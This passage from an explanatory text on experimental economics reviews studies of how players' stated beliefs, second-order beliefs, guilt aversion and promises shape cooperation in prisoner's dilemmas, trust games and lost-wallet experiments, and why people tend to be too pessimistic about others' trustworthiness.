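Random choices would have been best responses half the time. Nyarko and Schotter also fitted a logit model to each student's choices. Its mean squared error was 0.126 with stated beliefs and 0.206 with inferred beliefs, even when the inferred beliefs used the best discount weight for each student. Predicting 50 percent every time would give an error of 0.25.

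However, the stated beliefs predicted the opponent slightly less well than the opponent's past moves did. The students earned an average of $4.26 for their predictions and would have earned $4.43 by reporting how often the opponent had made each move so far. Nyarko and Schotter note that the quadratic rule penalizes beliefs that swing, and that the stated beliefs would have scored higher under a linear rule. But a linear rule rewards exaggeration, so a higher score under it is weak evidence that the beliefs were accurate. The students may have followed hunches, or they may have chosen a move first and then stated a belief to match.

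The discount weights also show that inferred beliefs can be misleading. The weight that brought inferred beliefs closest to the stated ones was around 1 for most students, but the weights estimated from choices were centred around 0. A researcher with only the choices would have concluded that a typical student reacted mainly to the opponent's last move. Neither weight described the stated beliefs well, and a weight near 1 fit best only because it produces steady beliefs near the middle of the range over which the stated beliefs swung.

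### When inferred beliefs predict better

Inferred beliefs, however, predicted row players' choices better than stated beliefs did in Rutström and Wilcox's asymmetric matching game, where row players could win 19 points with one action and only 1 with the other. The column players' results resembled Nyarko and Schotter's, so the ranking depended on the player's role.

The inferred beliefs that did better came from an extended formula, in which a player tracks how the partner tends to respond to each combination of moves, such as what the column player does after the row player has just won the 19 points. Inferred beliefs from the ordinary formula also predicted somewhat better than stated beliefs, but the difference was not statistically convincing. Stated beliefs were slightly better than those from the ordinary formula at predicting when row players would switch actions.

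Inferred beliefs have an advantage in such comparisons because researchers fit the weight and the starting belief to the same choices that the beliefs are then used to predict, while stated beliefs are fixed in advance. A fairer test would estimate the weights from some players or rounds and predict the choices in others. But this advantage cannot fully explain the result, since Nyarko and Schotter also fitted the weights and still found that stated beliefs predicted choices better.

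The result also fits Rutström and Wilcox's suggestion that players have to construct the beliefs they state. A player's own estimate of the belief behind a choice can be worse than a researcher's.

### Choosing a move to teach the partner

Both comparisons test how well beliefs explain the next move, but players can also choose a move to influence what their partner does later. Rutström and Wilcox found signs of this in all their groups. Row players chose the action with the 19-point prize less often than their current beliefs implied, presumably because choosing it would teach the column player to avoid the move that row players needed to win the prize.

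Hyndman and co-authors found that some players act as teachers in repeated games. They choose moves to shape what the opponent will expect, even when another move would earn more given their current beliefs, so a best-response test classifies these moves as mistakes. Play seems to reach an equilibrium more readily when teachers are present.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player may cooperate to teach the co-player. Whether this benefits the player depends on the co-player's whole strategy, meaning the plan for responding to each possible history. Suppose two rounds of the example game remain and a selfish player is certain that the co-player will cooperate in the first. The player will defect in the last round regardless.

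| Co-player's strategy | Points from cooperating, then defecting | Points from defecting twice |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates whatever happens | 5 + 7 = 12 | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| Cooperates until someone defects, then always defects | 5 + 7 = 12 | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| Cooperates now and defects in the last round whatever happens | 5 + 3 = 8 | 7 + 3 = 10 |

The player's belief about the next move is the same in all three cases, but cooperating is in the player's own interest only against the second strategy, Grim. A researcher who asks only about the next move therefore cannot tell whether the player cooperated out of self-interest.

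### How beliefs change when players know the end

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2024) studied beliefs in two versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one, each match lasted exactly eight rounds. In the other, each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, so matches also averaged eight rounds but had no known end. Their 2021 version of the paper, which has the same title, gives the details.

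The 302 participants got a new partner after each match. They played the first four matches without any mention of beliefs, to limit the questions' influence on play. From the fifth match on, after making each move but before seeing the result, they stated the probability that their partner had cooperated. The experimenters paid them for accuracy using the binarized rule. The figures below are mostly from each session's last matches, when players had experience.

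| | Eight rounds | No known end |
|---|---|---|
| Largest average error in rounds 1 to 8 | 9.5 points too optimistic (round 7) | 11 points too pessimistic (round 1) |
| Stated chance of cooperation in round 8 after seven rounds of mutual cooperation | below 60% | above 95% |
| Cooperated in round 1 despite a stated belief below 50% | 55% | 39% |
| Cooperated in round 1 with a stated belief above 50% | 87% | 94% |

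Averaged over the rounds, beliefs were within about two points of actual cooperation in both versions. People also revised their beliefs sharply in response to events. Those who cooperated in round 1 while their partner defected lowered their estimate by more than 40 points on average.

Players looked ahead. After seven cooperative rounds, the weighted formula gives a belief of 100 percent whatever the discount weight, but players in the eight-round version held lower beliefs. They still underestimated how sharply cooperation would fall. Players who had cooperated with each other through round 6 expected a drop in round 7 only about 60 percent as large as the actual one. Experience did not remove this error in round 7 because, although players became more pessimistic over the matches, they also began to defect earlier.

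The 55 percent figure illustrates a problem in measuring willingness to cooperate. Cooperating while expecting defection suggests altruism in a one-shot game, but it can be selfish in this repeated one. The payoffs were 51 each for mutual cooperation, 39 each for mutual defection, 63 for a lone defector and 22 for a lone cooperator. Suppose a selfish player thinks that the partner either plays Grim or always defects. The player could cooperate until the partner defects, and defect in round 8 regardless. This earns 420 points against Grim, compared with 336 for defecting throughout. Against a partner who always defects, it earns 295, compared with 312. Cooperating in round 1 therefore gives a higher expected payoff if the player thinks the chance of Grim is above 17 percent.

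### From beliefs about moves to beliefs about strategies

Aoyagi and colleagues inferred strategies from the round-by-round answers, because asking about strategies directly might have changed how people thought about the game. In their simplified example, a player considers only three strategies: always defect, always cooperate and Grim.

1. Before round 1, the player gives cooperation a 60 percent chance. Only one of the strategies starts with defection, so "always defect" must have a probability of 40 percent.
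2. In round 1 the player defects and the partner cooperates, which rules out "always defect".
3. The player now gives cooperation a 10 percent chance. After the player's defection, Grim prescribes defection and "always cooperate" prescribes cooperation, so the player must consider Grim nine times as likely.
4. Dividing the original 60 percent in that ratio gives 54 percent for Grim and 6 percent for "always cooperate".

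The full method uses ten strategies and allows for errors. To get enough data, Aoyagi and colleagues sorted people by the strategy that best described their own moves, then estimated one set of beliefs for each group. They could then check how well a group's strategy would do if its beliefs were right.

| Version | Strategy | Estimated share of players | How the strategy does at the group's own beliefs |
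|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rounds | Grim until round 6, then defect | 30% | Best |
| Eight rounds | Grim until round 7, then defect | 22% | Earns 90% of the best payoff |
| Eight rounds | Always defect | 12% | Close to the worst |
| No known end | Copy the partner's last move (tit for tat) | 36% | Almost exactly the best |
| No known end | Grim | 18% | Almost exactly the best |
| No known end | Always cooperate | 11% | Worst |

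Most people chose strategies that made sense for earning money, given what they expected. Their optimism was often about when their partners would defect. Those who planned to defect in round 8 gave no weight to partners who would defect from round 7, although defecting from round 7 was the most common strategy. Such small errors help sustain cooperation, because someone who expects their partner to cooperate for longer has reason to do the same.

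The two groups that did badly are the most interesting for measuring willingness to cooperate. People who always cooperated in the version without a known end believed that 80 percent of others also cooperated unconditionally. They could have exploited this but did not, which suggests they cared about more than their own points. In the eight-round version, people who always defected thought that three in four partners would cooperate until someone defected or until round 7. They gave up money by not cooperating at first, so pessimism about their partners does not explain their defections. They may have been unwilling to cooperate, or may not have thought ahead.

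Both conclusions are tentative. The method could assign only about 5 percent of players to the group of unconditional cooperators, so the estimate of their beliefs is based on very few people. The method also assumes that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and that everyone in a group shares the same beliefs.

Knowing the partner's strategy does not guarantee a good reply, either. In an experiment by Duffy and co-authors, which Aoyagi and colleagues describe, people failed to best respond to robots even though they knew the robots played Grim.

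### Asking about strategies directly

Gill and Rosokha (2024), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked participants directly for their beliefs about others' strategies. At Purdue University, 394 participants played 25 matches with changing partners, and each round had a 75 percent chance of being followed by another. Before each match, participants picked one of ten strategies from a list, and the computer played it for them. In the first and last matches, they also estimated how common each strategy was among the other participants, and the experimenters paid them for accuracy under the quadratic rule. An earlier version with the same title (Gill and Rosokha, 2020) also describes this design.

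Participants had practised only against themselves, so their first answers show what people expect before playing against anyone else. On average, these answers matched the real mix of strategies quite well, and they became more accurate by the last match. Most people chose strategies that performed well given their beliefs, as in the study by Aoyagi and colleagues. Beliefs from the first match predicted how much a person cooperated throughout the experiment.

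Averaging may partly explain the good match at the start. The largest cluster of participants spread their estimates almost evenly over the ten strategies, which could reflect real uncertainty or little thought.

Gill and Rosokha also gave different groups different rewards for mutual cooperation, ranging from 32 to 48 points. In the first match, the size of the reward affected players' behaviour more strongly than their beliefs. The higher reward therefore seems to have encouraged cooperation partly by making it more valuable to players, and not only by making them more optimistic about others.

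People who described themselves in a survey as trusting cooperated more on average. In the first match, however, they neither cooperated more nor expected more cooperation than others did. They reacted more strongly to cooperative partners, while less trusting people reacted more strongly to uncooperative ones. By the last match, the trusting participants expected more cooperation. A researcher who measured only late play might have mistaken this learned optimism for a stronger initial preference for cooperating.

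### Reading early and late choices differently

A player who cooperates to keep a partner cooperating may have no cooperative preference. Gill and Rosokha cite a survey in which Dal Bó and Fréchette argue that the main motive for cooperating in indefinitely repeated games is strategic. Early cooperation in a long game is therefore poor evidence of willingness, even when the researcher knows what the player expects the partner to do next.

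With two rounds left, the researcher can ask the player how likely the partner is to cooperate in the last round if the player cooperates now, and how likely if the player defects now. In the example game, a selfish player earns 1 + p fewer points on average by cooperating now, where p is the chance that the partner cooperates now. In the last round, this player defects and earns 4 points more if the partner cooperates (7 instead of 3). Cooperating now therefore raises the player's expected total only if the first answer exceeds the second by more than (1 + p)/4. If p is 0.8, the difference has to be above 45 percentage points. A player who reports a smaller difference and still cooperates probably has a motive other than earning points.

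In a round that both players know to be the last, teaching has no value, so researchers can compare the choice with the player's cooperation threshold as in a one-shot game. But defecting in that round, as GPT-5.2 did in the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, does not prove that a player is unwilling to cooperate. In the study by Aoyagi and colleagues, even players who had seen seven rounds of mutual cooperation put the chance of an eighth such round below 60 percent. The inequity-averse player with a threshold of 80 percent would defect with that belief.

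The last round also comes after a shared history, so players may cooperate out of gratitude or defect out of resentment. A one-shot game with a new partner avoids this, and it is the only option when the repeated game has no known end. However, players' beliefs about a stranger can differ greatly from their beliefs about a familiar partner, so the researcher has to ask for a new prediction in the one-shot game.

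## Measuring what players think is expected of them

Some players may cooperate because they don't want to disappoint a co-player who is counting on them. Their choice then depends on a second-order belief, which is what they think the co-player expects of them. Asking players what the co-player will do does not reveal this belief.

### Guilt aversion

Economists call this motive guilt aversion. A guilt-averse player i values an outcome at

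Uᵢ = xᵢ − γ·max(eⱼ − xⱼ, 0).

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the two players' payoffs, eⱼ is the payoff that i thinks j expects, and γ measures how much i dislikes letting j down. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, "guilt" means a dislike of earning more than the other player. Under the definition used here, a guilt-averse player can take most of the money without feeling guilty if the co-player expected no more than what is left.

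*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested this idea in a trust game. The first mover can opt out, which gives both players $5, or trust the second mover. The second mover can then keep $14 and leave the first mover with nothing, or cooperate by taking $10 and rolling a die. The roll gives the first mover $12 with a probability of 5/6 and otherwise nothing, for an average of $10. Because of the die, a first mover who gets nothing cannot tell whether the second mover was selfish or the roll was unlucky.

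Let q be the second mover's guess of the probability that the first mover assigns to cooperation. If the guess is right, the first mover expects 10q dollars. Cooperating is worth 10 to the second mover, and keeping the money is worth 14 − 10γq, where γ is the weight the second mover puts on disappointing that expectation. If γ is 0.8, cooperating is worth more than keeping the money when q is above 0.5.

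- At q = 0.7, the second mover thinks the first mover expects $7. Keeping the money is worth 14 − 5.6 = 8.4, so this player cooperates.
- At q = 0.3, the second mover thinks the first mover expects $3. Keeping the money is worth 14 − 2.4 = 11.6, so the same player keeps it.

This player switches at q = 0.5. A player with γ below 0.4 keeps the money at any q.

### What promises did to trust

In some of the groups Charness and Dufwenberg studied in Santa Barbara, one player could write the other a message before the game. After everyone had chosen, first movers guessed what share of second movers had cooperated. Second movers guessed the average guess of the first movers who had trusted. A guess within five percentage points of the correct figure earned $5.

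| Payoff for opting out | Messages | First movers who trusted | Second movers who cooperated | Average guess by second movers who cooperated | Average guess by those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | None | 56% | 44% | 54% | 40% |
| $5 | From second mover | 74% | 67% | 73% | 45% |
| $5 | From first mover | 67% | 39% | 70% | 50% |
| $7 | None | 23% | 25% | 69% | 42% |
| $7 | From second mover | 47% | 49% | 67% | 37% |

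Messages from second movers raised both trust and cooperation. Inequity aversion cannot explain why second movers cooperated more, because a message does not change anyone's payoff. In all five groups, second movers who cooperated thought that first movers expected more cooperation, as guilt aversion predicts.

Promises seem to account for most of the effect. Of the 48 second movers who promised to cooperate, 79 percent did so, compared with 33 percent of the 43 who could send a message but made no promise. However, second-order beliefs differed by only 8 points between those who promised and those who did not (63 against 55 percent). In a regression Charness and Dufwenberg report for two of the groups with messages, a difference that size changes the chance of cooperation by at most about 9 percentage points.

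The wording of the question may partly explain this. The question was about all first movers who had trusted, so second movers could believe that a promise had raised their own partner's expectations and still give the same answer.

Projection is a bigger problem. People who plan to cooperate may assume that other second movers will do the same and that first movers can foresee this. Their choice then shapes their second-order belief, and Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Projection alone could even produce gaps as large as those in the table, which are between 15 and 30 points. In the earlier example, cooperators and defectors who reason only from their own choice can rationally differ by 33 points in the share of people they expect to cooperate. If they also assume that first movers predict that share correctly, their second-order beliefs will also differ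 by 33 points.

### Telling players what their partner expects

In *Testing guilt aversion*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2010) avoided projection by telling players their partner's actual guess before they chose. The partners did not know that anyone would see their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate them to make the other player feel guilty. An earlier version, *Testing Guilt Aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2007), describes three experiments. One used a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say.

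| Game | Pairs | Correlation between the partner's guess and generosity | Approximate upper end of the 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, Stockholm | 84 | −0.08 | 0.14 |
| Trust game with a choice of amounts to return, Bergen | 88 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, Bergen | 44 | −0.07 | 0.23 |

In the last of these games, second movers who cooperated had seen an average guess of 42 percent, while those who didn't cooperate had seen 46 percent. The corresponding stated beliefs in Santa Barbara were 54 and 40 percent. Projection therefore probably explains much of the original correlation, although a modest effect of guilt could easily go undetected in a sample of 44 pairs.

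Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner (2015), in *Surprising Gifts*, object to this design because players who learned that the experimenters had kept something from their partners may have suspected that the experimenters were hiding other things too. The secrecy may also have reduced guilt, because a partner who doesn't know that the player saw the guess cannot conclude that the player let them down on purpose. In a separate experiment, Khalmetski and colleagues varied whether recipients knew about the disclosure. The results supported their prediction that dictators give less when recipients cannot tell what the dictator intended.

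Another weakness is that the partners guessed the average or most common behaviour of the whole group on the other side. A player who saw such a guess learned what the partner expected of people in general, which may not feel like a personal expectation. The player had also done nothing to create that expectation.

### Opposite reactions that cancel out

Individuals can respond to expectations even when the correlation across people is near zero. Khalmetski and colleagues repeated the dictator experiment and again found no overall correlation, but they also asked each dictator how much they would give at many levels of the recipient's expectation. Many dictators responded systematically, some giving more to recipients who expected more, as guilt aversion predicts, and others giving less.

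Some dictators give less when the recipient expects more. Khalmetski and colleagues explain this by a wish to surprise people pleasantly, which is easier when the recipient expects little. Suppose one dictator gives 20, 40 and 60 units to recipients who expect 20, 40 and 60, and another gives them 60, 40 and 20. The average gift is 40 at every level of expectation, although both dictators base their gifts on what the recipient expects.

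Asking the same person about many levels may suggest to them that their answers should differ. Levati and Zultan raise the same objection to contribution schedules. Khalmetski and colleagues did address the secrecy in two further experiments. Everyone knew who would learn what, and recipients decided whether to disclose their guesses, under a procedure meant to prevent strategic exaggeration. The central results were the same.

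The overall correlation is still the relevant number for predicting average cooperation. Telling players that their partners expect a lot would make some more generous and others less generous, with little change in the total.

### Do people keep promises for their own sake?

A promise might work without any help from second-order beliefs, if people simply dislike breaking their word. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two explanations by switching partners after they had exchanged promises. In each of eight rounds, 192 students in Jena went through these steps:

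1. Two players chatted, and usually both promised to cooperate.
2. The computer made one of them the dictator, who then faced the same choice as the second mover in Charness and Dufwenberg's game, in euros.
3. Half of the dictators got a new recipient and could read that recipient's earlier chat. Recipients did not learn whether a switch had taken place.
4. The dictator chose, while the recipient guessed what the dictator would do. The dictator then guessed the recipient's guess.

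A recipient who was promised something should have the same expectations whether or not the computer has switched the dictators. If dictators only want to avoid disappointing recipients, they should honour another dictator's promise as often as their own. The table shows how dictators who had made a promise behaved.

| Recipient | Average second-order belief | Dictators who cooperated |
|---|---|---|
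| Original partner, who had this dictator's promise | 80% | 73% |
| New partner, who had someone else's promise | 76% | 54% |
| New partner, who had no promise | 62% | 52% |

Dictators kept their own promises much more often than other people's, although their second-order beliefs were nearly the same in both cases. Among dictators with new partners, beliefs differed by 14 points but cooperation differed by only 2. Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping promises as such.

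Other evidence fits this less well. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, let players send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and they behaved much as players did without messages. If people dislike breaking their word, a ready-made promise should also bind them, unless it feels less like their own word than a sentence they wrote themselves. Vanberg's players made promises to each other, so a dictator who broke one was also going back on an agreement.

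Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, object that switching partners breaks the link between a promise and the expectation it creates. Dictators may feel responsible only for expectations they have raised themselves. In that case, guilt aversion alone could explain why they treated new partners worse.

Their own experiment, with 280 students in Los Angeles, kept partners together and used two random devices to vary expectations. After the dictator had sent a message, one of the devices determined whether the dictator could give the recipient anything. The "reliable" device allowed this with probability 5/6 and the "unreliable" one with probability 1/6. Both players knew which device was in use, but only the dictator learned, before choosing, whether giving was possible. A dictator who could give might therefore face a recipient who expected a lot or one who expected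 very little, depending on the device.

Dictators who had made a promise gave $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. They thought recipients expected $7.18 and $1.28, respectively, so the gift rose by about 10 cents for each extra dollar they thought was expected. Without a promise, the device made no significant difference. Ederer and Stremitzer call this conditional guilt aversion, meaning that expectations matter to people who have made a promise.

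They note that their design does not test the condition itself very well, because the people who chose to make promises may also feel guilt more easily. Each dictator also answered for both devices, which may have encouraged different answers.

*Promises, Expectations & Causation* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2018) varied both promises and expectations. It repeated Vanberg's game with 192 students in Rome, but with a 25 or 75 percent chance of a switch, known to both players. Recipients who had been promised something expected less when a switch was likely, presumably because they trusted a stranger less to keep the promise. The table again covers dictators who had made a promise.

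| | 25% chance of a switch | 75% chance of a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Average second-order belief, before learning about the switch | 80% | 66% |
| Cooperated with the original partner | 51% | 58% |
| Cooperated with a new partner who had someone else's promise | 47% | 28% |

Higher expectations did not make dictators keep their own promises more often, which counts against conditional guilt aversion. Dictators did cooperate more with new partners, to whom they had promised nothing, when expectations were higher. The difference between own and other people's promises was large when a switch was likely, but only 4 points when it was unlikely. The result for new partners is tentative because Di Bartolomeo and colleagues did not measure what dictators thought these partners expected, and the 47 percent comes from only 47 decisions.

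These experiments suggest that promises raise cooperation by more than second-order beliefs can explain, and that the effect of expectations is smaller and varies with the experimental design. If players cooperate more after talking to each other, researchers should not attribute the whole increase to greater optimism, since a promise may also make a player more willing to cooperate.

### How to ask

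Researchers measure a second-order belief by asking the co-player how likely the player is to cooperate, then asking the player to guess that answer. In Vanberg's version, recipients ticked one of five boxes, from "certainly" cooperating to "certainly" not, and dictators earned €0.50 if they guessed the right box. This method is easy to understand, but it shows only which answer the dictator thinks is most likely, whereas the formula for guilt aversion uses the average expectation.

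The payment rewards players for predicting what the co-player reports, which may differ from what the co-player believes. If players think that co-players move their answers towards 50 percent, they should move their guesses that way too. Vanberg prevented hedging by paying for beliefs only in rounds where the game outcome was not paid.

If the players have exchanged messages, the experimenter should ask what each player thinks their own partner expects of them, because an average over all partners doesn't show the effect of a particular message. In a trust game, the question should also be about a first mover who has chosen to trust. First movers who trust tend to expect more than those who opt out, so an average over all first movers would be too low.

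Choosing when to ask involves the same trade-off as for first-order beliefs, but asking before the choice may affect play more. A player who has just estimated how much the partner is hoping for may feel guiltier about keeping the money. Ederer and Stremitzer asked for the expected payoff in dollars before the choice, partly to draw players' attention to that expectation. Charness and Dufwenberg asked after the choice and without warning, so the question could not affect play, but players could adjust their answers to fit what they had done.

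A stated second-order belief cannot show that expectations caused a choice, whether players report it before or after choosing. To test for causation, the researcher can ask players what they would do at each of several levels of cooperation their partner might expect, then carry out the choice for the level the partner actually reported. Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi (2016), in *Public goods games and psychological utility*, applied this method to a public goods game. Comparing these answers with those of a second group, in which each player sees only one level, would show whether seeing several levels itself makes people vary their answers.

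### When the extra question matters

Asking players what they think is expected of them probably adds little in an anonymous one-shot game without communication, because the average relation between these beliefs and behavior was weak in the experiments by Ellingsen and colleagues. The question is more useful in trust games and when players can make promises or tell each other what they hope for.

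Leaving it out can make a guilt-averse player look like a different type. In the example game, let p be the chance that the co-player cooperates and q the chance of cooperation that the player thinks the co-player expects. By defecting, the player leaves a cooperator 3q points short of what they expected, and a defector 4q points short. The expected gain from cooperating is then

−1 − p + γq(4 − p).

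With γ at 0.8 and p at 0.9, this player cooperates if q is 0.9 and defects if q is 0.6. A researcher who knows only p would classify the defection as unwillingness to cooperate, although the player would have cooperated with someone who seemed to expect it.

If the player assumes that the co-player is as optimistic as they are, q equals p. The player then cooperates whenever p is above about 57 percent and looks like an ordinary conditional cooperator, but this pattern is due entirely to q. At a fixed q, a higher p makes cooperating less attractive, because there is more to gain from exploiting a cooperator and the co-player's disappointment is smaller.

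Tests that change players' beliefs about what a co-player will do may also change what players think is expected of them. News that nine out of ten people in the co-player's pool cooperated raises p, but may also suggest that the co-player expects cooperation in return. A row in a contribution schedule where the others give everything may do the same. To separate the two beliefs, a researcher can form two pools with the same number of cooperators, one whose members said they expected cooperation and one whose members did not. The researcher then tells each player which pool the co-player comes from.

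## Comparing expectations with how others really behave

A researcher who knows what players expected can check whether those expectations were right. If a player defected because they expected their co-player to defect, accurate information would change their choice only if that expectation was wrong.

### Belief error for one player and for a group

A player's belief error is the cooperation rate they said they expected from their co-players minus the actual rate. If a player expects 50 percent of the others to cooperate and 70 percent do, the error is −20 percentage points. Negative errors indicate pessimism and positive errors indicate optimism.

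A co-player's single move cannot show that a stated probability was wrong. Someone who gives the co-player a 70 percent chance of cooperating and then meets a defector may have judged the odds correctly. The researcher therefore needs the cooperation rate among everyone who could have been the co-player. If the question was about people in general, a sample of 60 estimates that rate only to within about 12 percentage points.

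A group's belief error is the average of its members' errors, so the errors of optimists and pessimists can cancel out. Suppose 60 percent of people cooperate, and four players expect 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. Their average expectation is right, but individually they are off by an average of 20 points. If all four are conditional cooperators with a threshold of 55 percent, accurate beliefs would lead all of them to cooperate, but the first two defect. If their thresholds are 80 percent, accurate beliefs would lead all of them to defect, but the last one cooperates.

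For conditional cooperators, correcting everyone's belief to the real rate r changes the cooperation rate by

(share with belief < threshold < r) − (share with r < threshold < belief).

In the example, this is +50 points with thresholds of 55 percent and −25 points with thresholds of 80 percent, although the group's belief error is zero in both cases.

In the London experiment by Blanco and colleagues, the 60 people who guessed expected on average that 51 percent of the others would repay cooperation, close to the actual 53 percent. But first movers who defected had guessed much lower percentages than those who cooperated. At the true rate, a typical defector would have earned more by cooperating.

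### Pessimism in trust games

The psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning have collected much of the evidence that people expect too little of others. *Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, describes a trust game in which the first player can keep $10 or send it to a stranger, who then receives $40. The stranger either splits the $40 equally or keeps it all, so the first player gains on average by sending the money if more than half of strangers share.

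Roughly 75 percent share, and participants underestimate this figure by 20 to 30 percentage points. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report similar results for students, non-students and children aged eight to ten. They also ran the game in 51 seminars for senior managers of an international bank, and every group underestimated how many of the others would share by at least 15 percentage points.

In 2010, Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested whether feedback would correct this error. According to PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, 120 participants watched 56 short videos of people who had played the second role, and decided each time whether to hand over €7.50, which would grow to €30. The participants fell into three groups:

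- One group never learned what the people in the videos had done.
- A second group learned it only about the people they had trusted.
- A third group learned it about everyone.

Participants expected 52 percent of the people in the videos to share, but 80 percent did. In the group with full feedback, the estimate rose to 71 percent, still 9 points too low. Fetchenhauer and colleagues later wrote that the bias vanished in this group, but the original paper, *Why So Cynical?*, claimed only a reduction. The other two groups remained about as pessimistic as before.

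Paying for accurate estimates did not remove the pessimism, so carelessness or excuse-making probably cannot explain all of it. But much of it could come from ignorance rather than cynicism. By the earlier calculation for projection, people who know only their own choice should expect 2/3 of others to act as they would. If a share r of people would share, the average expectation is

r × 2/3 + (1 − r) × 1/3 = (1 + r)/3.

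When the cooperation rate r is 80 percent, perfectly rational people would guess 60 percent on average, which is 20 points too low. When r is 20 percent, their average guess would be 20 points too high. A test for real cynicism therefore also needs games in which few people cooperate.

### Lost wallets

In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues tested honesty outside the laboratory by having assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets at reception desks in 40 countries and recording whether the staff contacted the owner. Some wallets contained no money and others contained the local equivalent of $13.45. In the United States, Britain and Poland, a third set contained $94.15.

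Worldwide, staff reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. The researchers then asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to predict the American results, and promised the members of the public a bonus for the most accurate answers. Smithsonian Magazine gives the actual American rates for these two kinds of wallet.

| Money in the wallet | Public's prediction | Economists' prediction | Actual rate |
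|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 69% | 39% |
| $13.45 | 65% | 69% | 57% |
| $94.15 | 55% | 66% | 72% (average of the three countries) |

Among the public, 64 percent wrongly predicted that wallets with more money would be returned less often, and only 18 percent predicted the increase that occurred. But people overestimated how often the two wallets with the least money would be returned, by 34 and 8 percentage points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people overestimate how much money tempts others, but not that they underestimate honesty in general.

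The World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing* (2025) finds that people underestimate how often strangers return lost wallets. It compares actual return rates for wallets containing money to expectations from a 2019 survey, which asked how likely a stranger would be to return a lost wallet. Across countries, the actual rate was 1.83 times the expected one. An older comparison in Toronto found an expected rate of 23 percent and an actual rate above 80 percent.

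The size of the gap in the 2019 survey depends on how the researchers turned answers into numbers. Respondents could choose "not at all likely", "somewhat likely" or "very likely", which the researchers counted as 0, 50 and 100 percent. If everyone thought the chance was 70 percent and answered "somewhat likely", the expected rate would be 50 percent. For the United States it was 34 percent, which is 23 points below the actual rate for a wallet with $13.45. People who gave Cohn and colleagues a percentage for the same wallet overestimated the rate by 8 points.

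The two questions also differed in substance, since a receptionist may be more likely to return a wallet than a passer-by. That can't be the whole explanation, because two-thirds of 200 wallets dropped in 20 North American cities also came back. The survey answers had a correlation of 0.62 with the return rates, so they seem to track real differences between countries and are better for ranking countries than for measuring how pessimistic people are.

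### Why expectations might be too low

Fetchenhauer and Dunning's main explanation is asymmetric feedback. People who trust someone find out whether they were right, but people who refuse to trust usually don't learn what the other person would have done.

Suppose that 80 percent of people are trustworthy and that trusting is profitable on average if more than 50 percent are. A player who starts with a belief of 40 percent never trusts anyone, so they never learn how partners would respond and their belief stays at 40 percent. Now suppose only 20 percent are trustworthy, and an optimist starts at 60 percent, with the belief weighted as if it came from ten past observations. If the first three partners cheat, the belief falls to 6/13, or 46 percent, and the optimist stops trusting. Because experience corrects optimists but not pessimists, a population that starts with accurate beliefs on average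 can become too pessimistic.

The feedback experiment supports this account, but it is puzzling that the second group's estimates did not improve. People in that group saw the outcome every time they trusted someone, and most of the people in the videos were trustworthy. Perhaps they credited their own judgement for the good outcomes and kept assuming that the people they had rejected would have cheated.

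Another explanation is that people overestimate how selfish others are. When Cohn and colleagues asked about the reasons behind the predictions, people expected self-interest to grow with the amount of money and concern for the owner to fade. They gave little weight to how much others want to avoid feeling like a thief. Similarly, PsyPost reports that managers expected 55 percent of people to lie in a die-rolling game, 25 percentage points more than did.

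Bad conduct may also be easier to notice and remember. People tell their friends about scams more often than about kept promises. *The smart move* (2019) points out that trust in the United States is near its lowest level in almost 50 years, although crime has fallen massively. This fits the idea that people's impressions have become less accurate, but crime rates are only a rough guide to how people treat each other in ordinary dealings.

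Finally, pessimism might be a form of caution. Psychologie Aktuell describes the idea that people underestimate others to avoid harmful mistakes ("better safe than sorry"). However, players can be cautious without holding wrong beliefs. A player who fears betrayal can estimate the probability of repayment correctly and still trust only when it is high.

### Where players are accurate or too optimistic

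Players in public goods games tend to be too optimistic when contributions are falling, because they update their beliefs slowly. Suppose a player who updates by Fischbacher and Gächter's formula starts by expecting the others to give 8 tokens, and they give 8, then 7, 6 and 5.

| Others' contribution | Player's expectation | Belief error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 8.0 | +1.0 |
| 6 | 7.6 | +1.6 |
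| 5 | 7.0 | +2.0 |

When players overestimate how much others will contribute, excessive pessimism does not explain why a player holds back. A conditional cooperator with accurate beliefs would contribute even less. In Aoyagi and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemmas, players were also too optimistic about others' cooperation near the end of games with a known length, but too pessimistic in the first round of games with no known end. The direction of the error can therefore depend on the rules and the round, even within one type of game.

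Expecting too much of others can also lower a person's income. Economists who compared trust with income in large surveys found that people with moderate trust had the highest incomes. Highly trustworthy people tended to assume that others were like them, took too many risks and were cheated more often. Less trustworthy people avoided being cheated but missed profitable opportunities. The estimated loss at either extreme was comparable to the income lost by not going to college.

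Fetchenhauer and colleagues emphasise the benefits of trust. They cite studies from the United States and Germany in which trusting people later had higher incomes, even after the researchers controlled for earlier income. They also cite a 2025 study that found no significant effect. These findings are compatible if most people trust somewhat less than they should and a minority trust too much. But researchers cannot randomly assign incomes or beliefs in a survey, so it is uncertain how much income people lose by trusting too little or too much.

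A wrong belief costs a player money only if it changes their choice. In the video experiment, a player who cared only about money should have trusted whether their belief was 52 percent or 80 percent. At 48 percent, the same player would have kept €7.50 and given up an average of €12 (80 percent of €15). The average belief was close to 50 percent, the point above which trusting pays, so small differences in belief between people could have large effects.

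### Does correcting beliefs raise cooperation?

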